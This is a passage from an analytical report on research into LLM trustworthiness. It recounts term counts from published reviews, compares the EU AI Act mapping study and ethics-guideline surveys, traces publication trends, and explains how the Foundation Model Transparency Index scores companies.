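The researchers acknowledge that they used a single database, which will have excluded some relevant peer-reviewed papers, and that they left out preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Leaving out preprints kept the sample to peer-reviewed work, but it was a serious loss in a field that moves this fast. Papers in the sample cited the preprint server arXiv 10,237 times, about ten times as often as the next source, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (1,021 times). Two of the frameworks compared earlier, by Liu and colleagues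 and by Sun and colleagues, are on arXiv.

### Recounting the terms

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues say they produced the counts by analysing the synonyms in their table of definitions. They printed the table, so anyone can repeat the count. In the recount below, each term counts once per entry, and variants such as "reliable" and "reliability" count as the same term.

| Term | Published count | Recount | Entries that list the term |
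|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 12 | 5 | 10, 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| Explainability | 9 | 2 | 2, 9 |
| Reliability | 9 | 6 | 3, 7, 9, 10, 16, 17 |

All three counts fall, but by very different amounts. Reliability moves narrowly ahead of transparency, while explainability, now in only two entries, is no longer among the most common terms. Integrity and benevolence each appear in four entries, yet neither is among the ten terms with a published count, even though three terms on that list have a published count of 4.

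The published numbers may be correct counts of something other than the printed synonyms. Their caption describes the terms as extracted from the reviewed papers, so the researchers may have counted words in the papers themselves or in the full definitions. In one definition, for example, a lack of transparency and explainability hinders trust, but only transparency appears among its synonyms. The researchers may instead have included terms from their table of 20 ways to improve trustworthiness. Adding these gives 15 for transparency, 11 for explainability and 9 for reliability, but only the reliability count matches the published figure.

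The recount is the better guide to what the table contains, because readers can check it. But it doesn't justify putting reliability first, since six mentions against five is no better a basis for a ranking than 12 against nine.

### Counting words without their meaning

Some of the mentions aren't claims about what makes an LLM trustworthy. Two of the five entries that list transparency come from consumer research, one on AI creativity with food and the other on hotel bookings and AI summaries of guest reviews. In both, transparency means telling people that an AI wrote something. According to these entries, people are more cautious about AI-generated content when it is labeled and trust it less when they know its source. A count of mentions gives these entries the same weight as a paper that says developers should disclose their training data.

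The entry on food also contains no explicit definition of trust. Another entry comes from a critic who objects to the phrase "trustworthy AI". An entry that lists "reliable" divides trust into a user's judgement that a platform gives accurate information and their belief that it cares about their interests. Both are attitudes, so the entry is about trust rather than trustworthiness. Selecting papers by the word "trust" in the abstract probably favoured research on users' attitudes over technical work on errors or consistency, which need not use the word.

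One entry in the academic count takes much of its list from a 2019 European Commission document on trustworthy AI. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues later compare their ten terms with the seven requirements of the Commission's expert group, and see some agreement between academic and policy perspectives. There probably is some, but the comparison is partly circular because the academic count already included the Commission's terms.

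### "Enabling principles" and "ethics washing"

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues take the high counts for transparency and explainability as a sign that these are "enabling principles", without which no other principle of trustworthiness or ethics can exist. They cite an earlier paper by the same lead author for this idea. They describe explainability as the second most frequent term, although by their own count it ties with reliability.

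How often people mention a property can't show that other properties depend on it. The claim that other properties depend on transparency is also too strong. A model can give the right dose in all 1,000 runs even if its developer has published nothing about it, though a parent relying on the answer would then lack a good reason to believe that the model is reliable. A weaker claim, that transparency helps people *check* other properties, would be easier to defend.

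Their criticism of the field has better support than their ranking. They argue that researchers keep proposing competing definitions and lists of principles, that work on LLM trustworthiness largely rebrands earlier work on responsible AI, and that developers still lack agreed practical guidance. Their table supports the point about competing definitions. Eight of its 18 entries list none of the three terms they rank as most common, and the closest the entries come to a shared basis is Mayer's model of trust between people, which a third of them use.

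They warn that this vagueness encourages ethics washing, in which organisations adopt the language of ethics to calm the public and resist legislation without committing to anything. They cite Google, which in early 2025 dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance, as evidence that voluntary principles are fragile, and conclude that the field needs binding law. The Google example does show that a company can withdraw a principle when it wants to. But the bibliometric data contains no evidence of bad faith among researchers, who may propose a new taxonomy simply because they think the last one was poor.

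### Sorting papers by the EU AI Act

In 2025, another group of researchers mapped a much larger literature and found a different order. They did a systematic mapping study, which sorts a large body of papers into categories to show where there is a lot of research and where there is little. They searched four databases in June 2024 and found 12,277 records, or 7,615 after removing duplicates. They then screened titles, abstracts and keywords, skimmed the full text in doubtful cases, and kept 2,735 studies. One researcher independently reassessed 260 of the 7,615 records for relevance and reached the same decision on 241 (92.7%). This figure doesn't measure how consistently they sorted the papers into categories afterwards.

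The researchers identified seven aspects of trustworthiness in the EU AI Act, used them as categories, and added an eighth for trustworthiness in general. One study could fall into several categories, and the assignments, or codes, add up to 5,089. The researchers reported each category's share of the codes. The last column below shows its share of the studies, which is easier to interpret.

| Category | Studies | Share of codes | Share of studies |
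|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1,496 | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Transparency | 927 | 18.2% | 33.9% |
| Data governance | 809 | 15.9% | 29.6% |
| Human oversight | 723 | 14.2% | 26.4% |
| Robustness | 597 | 11.7% | 21.8% |
| Trustworthiness in general | 403 | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74 | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Record-keeping | 60 | 1.2% | 2.2% |

More than half of the studies dealt with accuracy and about a third with transparency. The sample is large enough that chance can't explain the gap. The choice of categories is a more serious problem than sampling error.

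Explainability was not ranked because it had no category of its own. The researchers counted it under transparency, which they described as allowing people to interpret a system's outputs and use them effectively, with the help of clear instructions. If they had separated the two and the 927 studies had split evenly, each would have had about 464 studies, and they would have ranked fifth and sixth, behind robustness. The real split is unknown, and some studies would belong in both groups, but transparency's second place clearly depends on combining them.

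Reliability had no category either. It is split between accuracy, which in this scheme includes consistent performance throughout a system's life, and robustness. A category combining the two would easily have come first, since accuracy alone does. Its exact size can't be calculated from the published totals, because adding them would double-count studies that cover both.

Accuracy also has an advantage over the other categories because most papers that test a model report it. BERT, a 2018 Google model that researchers mostly use to classify text, accounts for 906 studies, compared with 1,099 for GPT models. Researchers who measure how accurately BERT labels film reviews may not be thinking about trustworthiness at all.

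The researchers left the word "accuracy" out of their search because it would have returned too many papers, and said that they covered it under "faithfulness". But faithfulness, by both their definition and the usual one, is a property of explanations, and a model can explain a wrong answer faithfully. The search for papers on accuracy was therefore partly a search for papers on explainability, which the researchers then had to classify under transparency or something else. Accuracy still came first, so the omission probably didn't help it, but the effect on transparency is harder to guess.

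The low figure for cybersecurity, 1.5%, needs similar caution because the researchers didn't search for that word, and relied on terms for safety and resilience to find the papers. Their definition of cybersecurity includes defences against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs, but other researchers often study adversarial inputs as part of robustness, as Wang and colleagues did in *DecodingTrust*. Some cybersecurity papers may therefore have been counted under robustness. The low figure is a good reason to look for a gap in the research, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

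### Guidelines from before ChatGPT

Transparency already came up most often in such counts before LLMs became widespread. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, most of them from companies, governments and research institutions. They found transparency in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoidance of harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47.

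Here too, transparency included explainability, along with interpretability, understandability, communication and disclosure. Reliability was not one of the 11 principles. The closest codes were "consistency", which came under justice and fairness, and "safety", which came under avoidance of harm. The review is good evidence that transparency in a broad sense was popular, but it provides no evidence about reliability.

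*Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) extended this kind of review to 200 guidelines and recommendations. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, the five most common principles were transparency (82.5% of documents), security (78%), justice (75.5%), privacy (68.5%) and accountability (67%). The transparency group also includes explainability and auditability, and the security group combines reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness. A guideline that covers only protection against hackers would count toward the 78%, so that figure doesn't show that reliability itself is the second most common principle.

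Transparency does not rank first in the earlier reviews by Hagendorff and by Fjeld and colleagues, which *Worldwide AI Ethics* also summarises. Each team chose its own documents and drew its own boundaries between principles, and either choice could change which principles rank highest.

The reviews that agree are not fully independent. A 2020 review for the Council of Europe covered 116 documents and found growing agreement on the same five principles as the 2019 review, but its authors, Ienca and Vayena, also co-wrote the 2019 review. Different teams probably also counted many of the same well-known guidelines. People who write guidelines read earlier ones, so a principle can spread because including it has become customary.

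The documents agree more on the word "transparency" than on how to achieve it. Jobin and colleagues found that some wanted organisations to disclose source code, while others asked for information about the use of data, the limitations of a system, or investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. The review for the Council of Europe also reported agreement on generic principles but sharp disagreement over what to do in practice.

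The guidelines also don't represent the whole world. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84 documents in the 2019 review, and no African or South American country issued one on its own. The review for the Council of Europe also described the global south as underrepresented.

Guidelines record what organisations say they value, while research papers on LLMs are a different kind of evidence. If Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues are right that much LLM research has rebranded older principles, the popularity of transparency in recent papers partly comes from these guidelines. Finding the word in both would then be weaker evidence than if the two had agreed independently.

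### Headings chosen in advance

Search terms can determine which dimensions a review identifies. For *A Comprehensive Survey on the Trustworthiness of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, Aljohani, Hou and colleagues (2025) narrowed 30,595 search results to 69 papers. They write that this screening identified truthfulness, privacy and safety, robustness, fairness and bias, and explainability as key dimensions. But all of these except bias were already among their search terms, and they kept papers for addressing those subjects, so the screening had little chance of identifying other dimensions.

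Neither transparency nor reliability was a search term or a heading in the survey. Aljohani and colleagues do describe explainability as a way to make outputs transparent, and robustness as consistently producing accurate and reliable outputs. They also use "reliability" throughout for the general goal that the five dimensions serve. Leaving the two terms out of the search and headings therefore doesn't mean that people who work on medical AI are indifferent to them.

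The survey's chart of recent research gives a rough idea of how much work falls under each heading, with 14 works on truthfulness, 14 on fairness and bias, 12 on explainability, nine on privacy, nine on robustness and five on safety. Explainability ranks third even when counted separately from transparency, which neither the guideline reviews nor the AI Act study can show. But it was also one of the search terms, and many of the 12 works concern methods of reasoning, such as prompting a model to work in steps or connecting it to a database of medical facts. These methods may improve a model's answers without showing why it produced them.

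### What holds up under different groupings

Counting transparency and explainability as one group in every review removes some of the disagreement. Transparency appears in five of the 18 entries and explainability in two others, so the group appears in seven, compared with six for reliability.

| Review | Sample | Transparency and explainability together | Reliability, or the closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
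| Jobin and colleagues | 84 guidelines | First of 11 principles | None |
| *Worldwide AI Ethics* | 200 guidelines | First | Second, in a group with safety and security |
| Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues, recounted | 18 entries | 7 entries | 6 entries |
| AI Act mapping study | 2,735 studies | Second of 8 categories | Accuracy first, robustness fifth |
| Aljohani and colleagues | 69 papers on health care | Third of 6 subjects (explainability only) | Truthfulness joint first, robustness joint fourth |

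Transparency in the broad sense ranks near the top across different kinds of documents, periods and methods. The reviews overlap, and transparency did not rank first in two earlier ones, but only a very unusual sample would push it far down the list. This is the part of the original finding that deserves some confidence.

The strength of the evidence for reliability depends on how the term is defined. If it includes accuracy and truthfulness, as in Liu and colleagues' framework, then reliability is probably the most studied dimension, and the AI Act study is much stronger evidence for this than the 18 entries. If it means only consistent performance over repeated use, none of these reviews measured how much research there is on it. For example, a paper that reports 90% accuracy from a single run would count as research on reliability only under the broader definition.

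Of the three dimensions, explainability has the weakest evidence for being among the most common. It usually ranks in the top three because it is grouped with transparency, and when counted alone it appears in two of the 18 entries in the printed table. The health care survey suggests that explainability can be a substantial research subject in its own right, at least in medicine. To test whether this holds more widely, reviewers would have to give explainability its own category, search for it and its synonyms as thoroughly as for the other dimensions, and have two people code each paper separately.

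Even a perfect count of papers would measure how much attention a topic gets, not how important it is. Record-keeping came last in the AI Act study, with 60 papers, but if an LLM told a parent to give a child ten times the correct dose of a medicine, investigators would want the system's logs before almost anything else.

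## How has research attention to trustworthiness grown and shifted?

Researchers published far more papers on the trustworthiness of LLMs in 2024 than in 2019, but much of the increase came from the growth of LLM research as a whole. Transparency's share of papers grew until about 2023 and then fell, while work on false output grew quickly. Explainability regained attention at one specialist workshop in 2026.

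### Yearly counts

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues counted papers by year, as did the study that mapped the literature using the EU AI Act. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, counts responsible-AI papers at six leading conferences and covers all AI, not only LLMs. The last column of the table shows LLM research in general, as counted in *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on LLM limitations. They searched four computer-science categories of arXiv for papers with an LLM-related keyword in the title or abstract.

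| Year | Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues | AI Act mapping study | Responsible AI at six conferences (Stanford HAI) | LLM papers on arXiv (Kostikova and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | 46 | 329 | – |
| 2020 | 1 | 94 | 489 | – |
| 2021 | 4 | 212 | 644 | – |
| 2022 | 12 | 327 | 696 | 5,726 |
| 2023 | 339 | 1,095 | 992 | 13,361 |
| 2024 | 1,434 | 960 (to June) | 1,278 | 27,700 |
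| 2025 | 213 (to 21 February) | – | 1,521 | 8,688 (to March) |

The first two columns are meant to measure roughly the same thing, yet in 2022 they differ by a factor of 27. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues relied on search terms, such as "generative AI", that few authors used before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so their 28-fold rise in 2023 is partly due to a change in vocabulary. The AI Act study used more databases and search terms, and it included older models such as BERT. BERT papers make up 39 of its 46 papers in 2019 and 197 of its 327 in 2022. The field's measured growth rate therefore depends on whether BERT counts as an LLM. Without the BERT papers, the study's count rises from 130 in 2022 to 820 in 2023, a sixfold increase instead of a threefold one.

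The counts for 2025 are harder to interpret. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had found 213 papers by 21 February and projected 1,278 for the whole year. They describe this as "continued momentum", although it is 11% below their figure for 2024. (Stanford HAI's count for 2024 is also 1,278, by coincidence.) They seem to have treated about seven weeks as two full months, since 1,278 is six times 213. Scaling by days instead gives about 1,495, slightly more than in 2024. Neither projection is reliable, because databases add papers late and unevenly. Stanford HAI's count, which covers the whole of 2025, rose 19% that year, after rising 29% the year before.

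### How much of the rise is just more LLM research?

The number of LLM papers on arXiv grew almost fivefold between 2022 and 2024, so work on trustworthiness would have grown a great deal even if researchers' interest in it had stayed the same. The two effects multiply:

growth in trustworthiness papers = growth in LLM papers × growth in trustworthiness papers per LLM paper

In 2023 the AI Act study's count grew by a factor of 3.35 and the number of LLM papers by a factor of 2.33, leaving a factor of 1.44 attributable to greater interest. Most of that year's rise therefore came from growth in LLM research. In 2024 Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues' count grew by a factor of 4.23 and the number of LLM papers by a factor of 2.07. The remaining factor was 2.04, so growth in LLM research and greater interest contributed about equally.

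These are rough estimates because the two counts being divided come from different sources. Many papers on trust appear in medical or education journals and are never posted to arXiv, and journals publish months later than preprint servers. The arXiv count is also imprecise. When Kostikova and colleagues had an LLM check the abstracts, it found that about a fifth of the papers that passed the keyword filter didn't mention LLMs.

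Their survey offers a better comparison because it takes both numbers from the same collection. They had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, rate each abstract from 0 to 5 for how fully it discusses the limitations of LLMs. They checked the ratings using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model's kappa with human annotators was 0.74, almost the same as the annotators' kappa with each other (0.75).

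Between 2022 and early 2025, the share of arXiv papers about LLMs rose nearly eightfold, while the share that discussed LLM limitations in some depth rose 28-fold. Work on limitations therefore grew faster than LLM research as a whole, and its share of that research rose about 3.5-fold, to roughly 30%.

Limitations include more than trustworthiness problems, such as weak reasoning and high computing costs. The survey's "Trustworthiness" topic, which covers concerns about the reliability, transparency and reproducibility of outputs, held steady at 40–45% of limitations papers. Because limitations papers were a growing share of LLM papers, trustworthiness papers were too, and by early 2025 they would amount to about one in eight LLM papers. That estimate could be double the true figure, because the survey also gives the topic's share as 21%, perhaps by counting topic labels instead of papers.

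General AI conferences show no such increase. Stanford HAI found that responsible AI made up about 8% of accepted papers at each of four large conferences in 2025, and describes this share as flat since 2019. The yearly figures vary more than "flat" implies. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the share fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS between 2023 and 2024, and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. The number of responsible AI papers across all six conferences more than quadrupled in six years, but their share at the general conferences did not clearly grow.

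Both findings can be true. Researchers who already worked on the fairness or security of other systems may have moved to LLMs. That would raise the share of such work within LLM research without changing its share of AI research overall.

### Transparency's share rose, then fell

In the AI Act study, which counts explainability as part of transparency, the share of papers on transparency rose from 26% in 2019 to 37% in 2023, while the share on accuracy fell from 65% to 58%. Stanford HAI also combines transparency with explainability. The table shows each as a share of its own yearly total.

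| Year | AI Act mapping study | Six conferences (Stanford HAI) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 26% | 27% |
| 2020 | 22% | 27% |
| 2021 | – | 29% |
| 2022 | 38% | 33% |
| 2023 | 37% | 40% |
| 2024 | – | 28% |
| 2025 | – | 27% |

The first figure in the AI Act column is weak evidence on its own because it rests on only 12 papers out of 46. Adding the 2020 papers gives 33 out of 140, or 24%, and the difference between that and 38% in 2022 is too large to put down to chance. The timing is more surprising, because transparency had already reached its higher share in 2022 and ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of that year, so ChatGPT wasn't what drew researchers to transparency.

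Transparency's share of papers almost certainly fell in 2024 after its earlier rise, although the AI Act study gives no figure for that year. The study's totals leave 365 transparency papers for 2021 and the first half of 2024 combined. For transparency to keep its 37% share, about 355 of those would have to be from 2024, leaving ten for 2021, fewer than half as many as in 2020. Accuracy's share also fell further, to 44%, while human oversight's rose from 16% in 2022 to 35%.

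The conference figures show the same peak and a clearer decline. Papers on transparency and explainability fell from 393 in 2023 to 355 in 2024, then recovered to 405 in 2025, but the total had grown so much that their share returned to its 2019 level. Over the same three years, papers on security and safety rose from 276 to 521 and then 641, making it the largest of the four subjects that Stanford HAI tracks. Security and safety thus regained part of its earlier share, which was 49% of responsible AI papers in 2019, compared with 42% in 2025. Fairness gained more in relative terms, rising from 17% to 30%. The fourth subject is privacy, so the Index has no series for reliability.

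### Six years of one workshop

*From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covers research up to 2026 from TrustNLP, a yearly workshop on trustworthy language technology. It sorts all 144 papers from the workshop's six editions into six dimensions, with explainability separate from transparency. It bases this scheme mainly on *TrustLLM*, refines it using *DecodingTrust*, and adds explainability because many of the early papers were about it. A paper can belong to several dimensions or none.

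| Edition | Papers | Truthfulness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 0 | 5 (63%) |
| 2022 | 8 | 0 | 4 (50%) |
| 2023 | 28 | 6 (21%) | 2 (7%) |
| 2024 | 21 | 5 (24%) | 3 (14%) |
| 2025 | 38 | 14 (37%) | 2 (5%) |
| 2026 | 41 | 13 (32%) | 13 (32%) |

One of the researchers labelled every paper from its title and abstract, and two LLMs, Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon Nova Lite 2.0, did the same independently. All three agreed completely on 87 papers (60%). For the rest, the researcher reviewed the LLMs' suggestions and made the final decision.

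| Dimension | Kappa, human and Sonnet 5 | Kappa, human and Nova Lite 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Privacy | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Robustness | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Explainability | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Truthfulness | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Machine ethics and safety | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Gupta and colleagues also report that the LLMs matched the human on more than 90% of individual decisions. But most papers belong to only one of the six dimensions, so an annotator who always answered "no" would have matched about 82% of the final labels. The kappa values are therefore more informative, and they are good enough to trust a jump from two papers to 13 but not a change of one or two.

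The growth in truthfulness research fits the change in the technology. Before 2023, most of the workshop's papers dealt with systems that classify or rank text, which can make errors but can't invent facts. Kostikova and colleagues found a similar change on arXiv, where hallucination's share of LLM papers more than tripled in 2023. Its later rise as a share of research on LLM limitations, however, was not statistically significant. Bias and fairness declined most clearly within that research, from a peak near 25% to about 13%. Fairness also lost share at TrustNLP, although the number of papers on it held up. These declines in share contradict Stanford HAI's conference figures, perhaps because two of its six conferences specialise in ethics and fairness.

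Gupta and colleagues describe research attention to explainability as U-shaped. Early papers mostly used post-hoc methods, which try to explain an output after the fact, for instance by scoring how much each input word mattered. Gupta and colleagues attribute the later recovery to mechanistic interpretability, which studies and alters the internal parts of a network. In their view, researchers returned to the question of why a model did something once new methods made it easier to answer.

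The numbers support a smaller recovery than the raw counts suggest. The 2026 edition had 13 explainability papers, more than any earlier edition, but their 32% share was about half of what it had been in 2021. The paper also gives the 2026 count as 13 in its table but 11 in its discussion. Sonnet 5 did not apply the explainability label to three of the papers that the human had labeled that way. Without those three, the count would be ten, still more than in any earlier edition.

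The explanation is only partly right. Many of the 2026 papers probe or steer a model's internals, but judging by their titles, at least three do not. One presents a set of Korean legal questions, another looks for words that predict deceptive reviews, and a third compares models' own explanations with human ones. The label also covers interpretability, and much of the renewed work in 2026 was on that. So far, this work would have been of little use to a patient or a loan applicant who wanted an explanation.

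Gupta and colleagues conclude more broadly that research on trust follows new AI capabilities after a delay, though they acknowledge that they identified this pattern in hindsight, from only four cases. Papers on truthfulness and robustness first appeared at the workshop in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. But the number of papers more than tripled that year, so several subjects were likely to appear for the first time. Companies also release notable models so often that any change in research will come shortly after a release.

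### Is the workshop typical?

Several of the researchers have organised TrustNLP, whose organisers write the call for papers and decide what to accept. To check whether the workshop reflects the wider field, they collected 2,169 papers from four larger language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL, EACL and EMNLP) and had Sonnet 5 label them. These were main-track papers from 2021 to 2026 with at least one of 30 words, such as "bias", "jailbreak" or "interpretability", in the title. The mix of dimensions at TrustNLP was close to the average of the four conferences.

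That is reassuring about the workshop's overall mix, although the choice of 30 words partly determined which papers were compared. The published comparison doesn't test the trends, because it adds all the years together. Explainability could have declined steadily at the larger conferences, with no recovery in 2026, and still have had the same six-year average.

The study can't show how attention to transparency or reliability changed, because it has no category for either. Work on reliability ends up under truthfulness, robustness or elsewhere. For example, the human labelled *Reliability Check*, a 2023 paper on how GPT-3's answers change with the wording of a question, as machine ethics and safety. Sonnet 5 labelled it as truthfulness, and Nova Lite gave it both of those labels and robustness. The study's text discusses it under truthfulness.

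Kostikova and colleagues track one part of reliability, which is how much a model's performance changes after a small edit to the prompt. They call this prompt sensitivity. Its share of papers on limitations fell from 10% to about 5% between 2023 and 2025. The decline was not statistically significant, but there is no sign here that interest in consistency grew along with interest in truthfulness.

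### From "responsible AI" to "trustworthiness"

Part of the growth may be relabelling. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues used software to group keywords into themes for each period and trace links between themes across periods. From 2019 to 2022 the themes were broad, such as "ethics" and "machine learning". In 2023 and 2024 they included "responsible AI" and "AI ethics". In 2025 "trustworthiness" appeared, linked mainly to the earlier "responsible AI", while "AI ethics" was linked to "disinformation". The researchers see this as support for their claim of rebranding.

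The map is weak evidence for that charge because its first period contains only 20 papers and its last covers about seven weeks. The search terms would also have missed papers that used only the term "responsible AI", so the map can't show whether one label replaced the other. Stanford HAI still uses "responsible AI" as the heading for much the same subjects in 2026.

A change in who writes about LLMs is easier to establish. In the AI Act study, health care rose from 8% of recorded application areas in 2022 to 23% in the first half of 2024, while language tasks such as translation fell from 23% to 12%. The three most-cited papers in the collection by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues all discuss what ChatGPT means for particular fields, including education, business and medicine.

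The country publishing the most responsible AI research may also have changed. Stanford HAI counts 812 responsible AI papers from China and 394 from the United States at the six conferences in 2025, compared with 322 and 788 in 2024. The reversal needs confirmation because it is so sharp, and especially because the previous edition of the Index gave different figures for 2024, 268 for China and 669 for the United States.

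The newer papers often study users' attitudes toward a model rather than its trustworthiness. In Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues' keyword network, "trust" appears alongside "acceptance", "adoption" and "perceptions", and they worry that researchers are reducing trust to whether users accept an LLM. A survey of whether nurses would use a chatbot adds as much to their publication count as a test of whether the chatbot gets doses right.

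## How is transparency measured?

Researchers measure transparency mainly by comparing what developers publish with a checklist. The best-known checklist is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which 13 AI companies averaged 41 points out of 100 in December 2025. Such scores are fairly good evidence of how much a company discloses, much weaker evidence that the disclosures are true, and no evidence that the model works well.

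### Who needs to know what?

Information about an LLM can be about the developer's process, the model, the use of AI in a particular exchange, or the sources of a single answer. In the example of the child's medicine, different people would want each kind of information.

| Subject | Example | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's process | Where the training data came from, and who tested the model before release | Regulators, auditors and researchers |
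| The model | How often it gets doses wrong, and for which medicines | The hospital pharmacist, and companies that build products on the model |
| The use of AI in an exchange | That software, not a nurse, wrote the reply | The parent |
| The sources of an answer | Which leaflet the figure of 15 milligrams per kilogram came from | The parent, or anyone else who checks the dose |

Users and researchers need different kinds of transparency. A pharmacy's chatbot could label every reply as AI-written and link to the right leaflet, which would give a parent using it most of what they need, even if the developer of the underlying model had published nothing about its training. A researcher checking whether the developer had trained the model on the test questions would not have the information they need. Stanford HAI puts most of this under one heading, "transparency and auditability", which ranges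 from telling people that an AI system is in use to letting authorised inspectors reconstruct how its developer trained it.

Testers can find out whether a product discloses its use of AI by using it. To check the sources of an answer, they can open each cited page and count how many support the claim, although a page can support an answer without having been used to produce it. The large indexes concentrate on information about the process and the model, which is harder to collect because companies scatter it over many documents or don't publish it.

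### How the index awards points

A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, so the term covers LLMs as well as image generators such as Midjourney. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored companies on 100 indicators for their flagship models. Each indicator is worth one point, with no half marks:

- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power, energy and money.
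- 30 "model" indicators cover its basic properties, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it reports misuse.

The researchers asked 23 companies to take part. Seven sent in reports addressing each indicator and had four to six weeks to prepare them. The researchers wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, that they considered too important to leave out. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, have no score.

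For the six reports they wrote, the researchers searched company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. They also had an AI agent built on Claude 4 search for information. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information the researchers had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so people had to check everything.

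Two researchers then independently marked each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89.4% of them. Most of the initial marks were zeros, so two people marking at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 57%. That makes Cohen's kappa roughly 0.75, which is good agreement.

Next, the companies saw their initial scores and could reply with corrections or new disclosures. They did so on an average of 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, mostly because of these replies, and this increase made up almost a quarter of the average final score.

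A company can earn a point without the public learning the fact in question. For example, a company that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, so it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. It can usually also earn the point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

### Marking one answer

The first upstream indicator, "data acquisition methods", requires the company to say how it obtained the data used to build its model. Other indicators in the group cover public datasets, web crawling, users' data, licensed data, new material from paid workers, and synthetic data generated by other models.

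In the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that houses the index, Google says that it uses "most of these industry methods" for Gemini 2.5. It lists web documents, code, images, audio and video among the initial training data. It says that later training used instructions paired with responses, records of human preferences, and examples of using software tools.

Google scored 0. Its answer may be accurate, but it mostly describes what the data is, and the indicator concerns how Google got it. Because Google wrote "most", readers also can't tell which methods it didn't use. A plain list of methods would have been shorter and more informative.

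### The results of December 2025

| Company | Score | Who wrote the report | Can anyone download the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | Company | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | Researchers | No |
| Google | 41 | Company | No |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | No |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Researchers | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | Company | Yes |
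| Alibaba | 26 | Researchers | Yes |
| Mistral | 18 | Researchers | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | Researchers | No |
| xAI | 14 | Researchers | No |

The exact average is 40.69, which some summaries give as 40. The three highest-scoring companies raise it considerably, and the other ten average just under 30. Those three sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more assurance than consumers do because they take on some of a model's risks.

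Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power, 29% for the model's impact after release, and 31% for how they acquired data. They did far better on acceptable use policies, at 69%. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data, and only IBM let outside parties such as auditors see it.

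A developer can release a model's weights for download without being transparent about the model. Developers of downloadable models score 50 points on average and the others 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The median score is 32 for developers of downloadable models and 37 for the others.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't (54 against 25). Some of that gap reflects a real difference in transparency, because the companies that took part also did somewhat better on six indicators that depend on public information, such as a change log. But writing a report also let them publish facts that no search would have found. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into taking part.

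### Did companies become more secretive?

The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Neither the rise nor the fall was mainly due to the same companies changing what they were willing to disclose routinely.

Much of the rise came from a change in method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but this time companies submitted reports and could include new information, which they did for an average of 16.6 indicators.

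The researchers also changed the indicators in 2025. Only nine stayed the same, 36 were modified, merged or split from old ones, and 55 were new. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, even "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

The list of companies also changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions, which accounts for most of the index's 17-point fall. The nine companies in both editions fell by six points on average, from about 55 to 49. The rest of the fall came from replacing five companies that had averaged about 63 with four newcomers that averaged 21.5. Mistral's drop from 55 to 18 accounts for much of the six-point fall, and the other eight companies fell by only about two points on average. IBM's rise from 64 to 95 slightly more than offset Meta's fall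 from 60 to 31. The six companies in all three editions scored seven points higher on average in 2025 than in 2023.

Better evidence of growing secrecy is that companies have stopped publishing some facts they used to disclose. In 2024, AI21 Labs said its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), and OpenAI said Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power. Neither company disclosed the same information about its 2025 flagship model. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

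Transparency was low in 2025, and several large companies had become less open, but "down 17 points" overstates the change. The December 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. Newer models have replaced the ones it covers, and disclosures about them may be better or worse.

### Model cards and system cards

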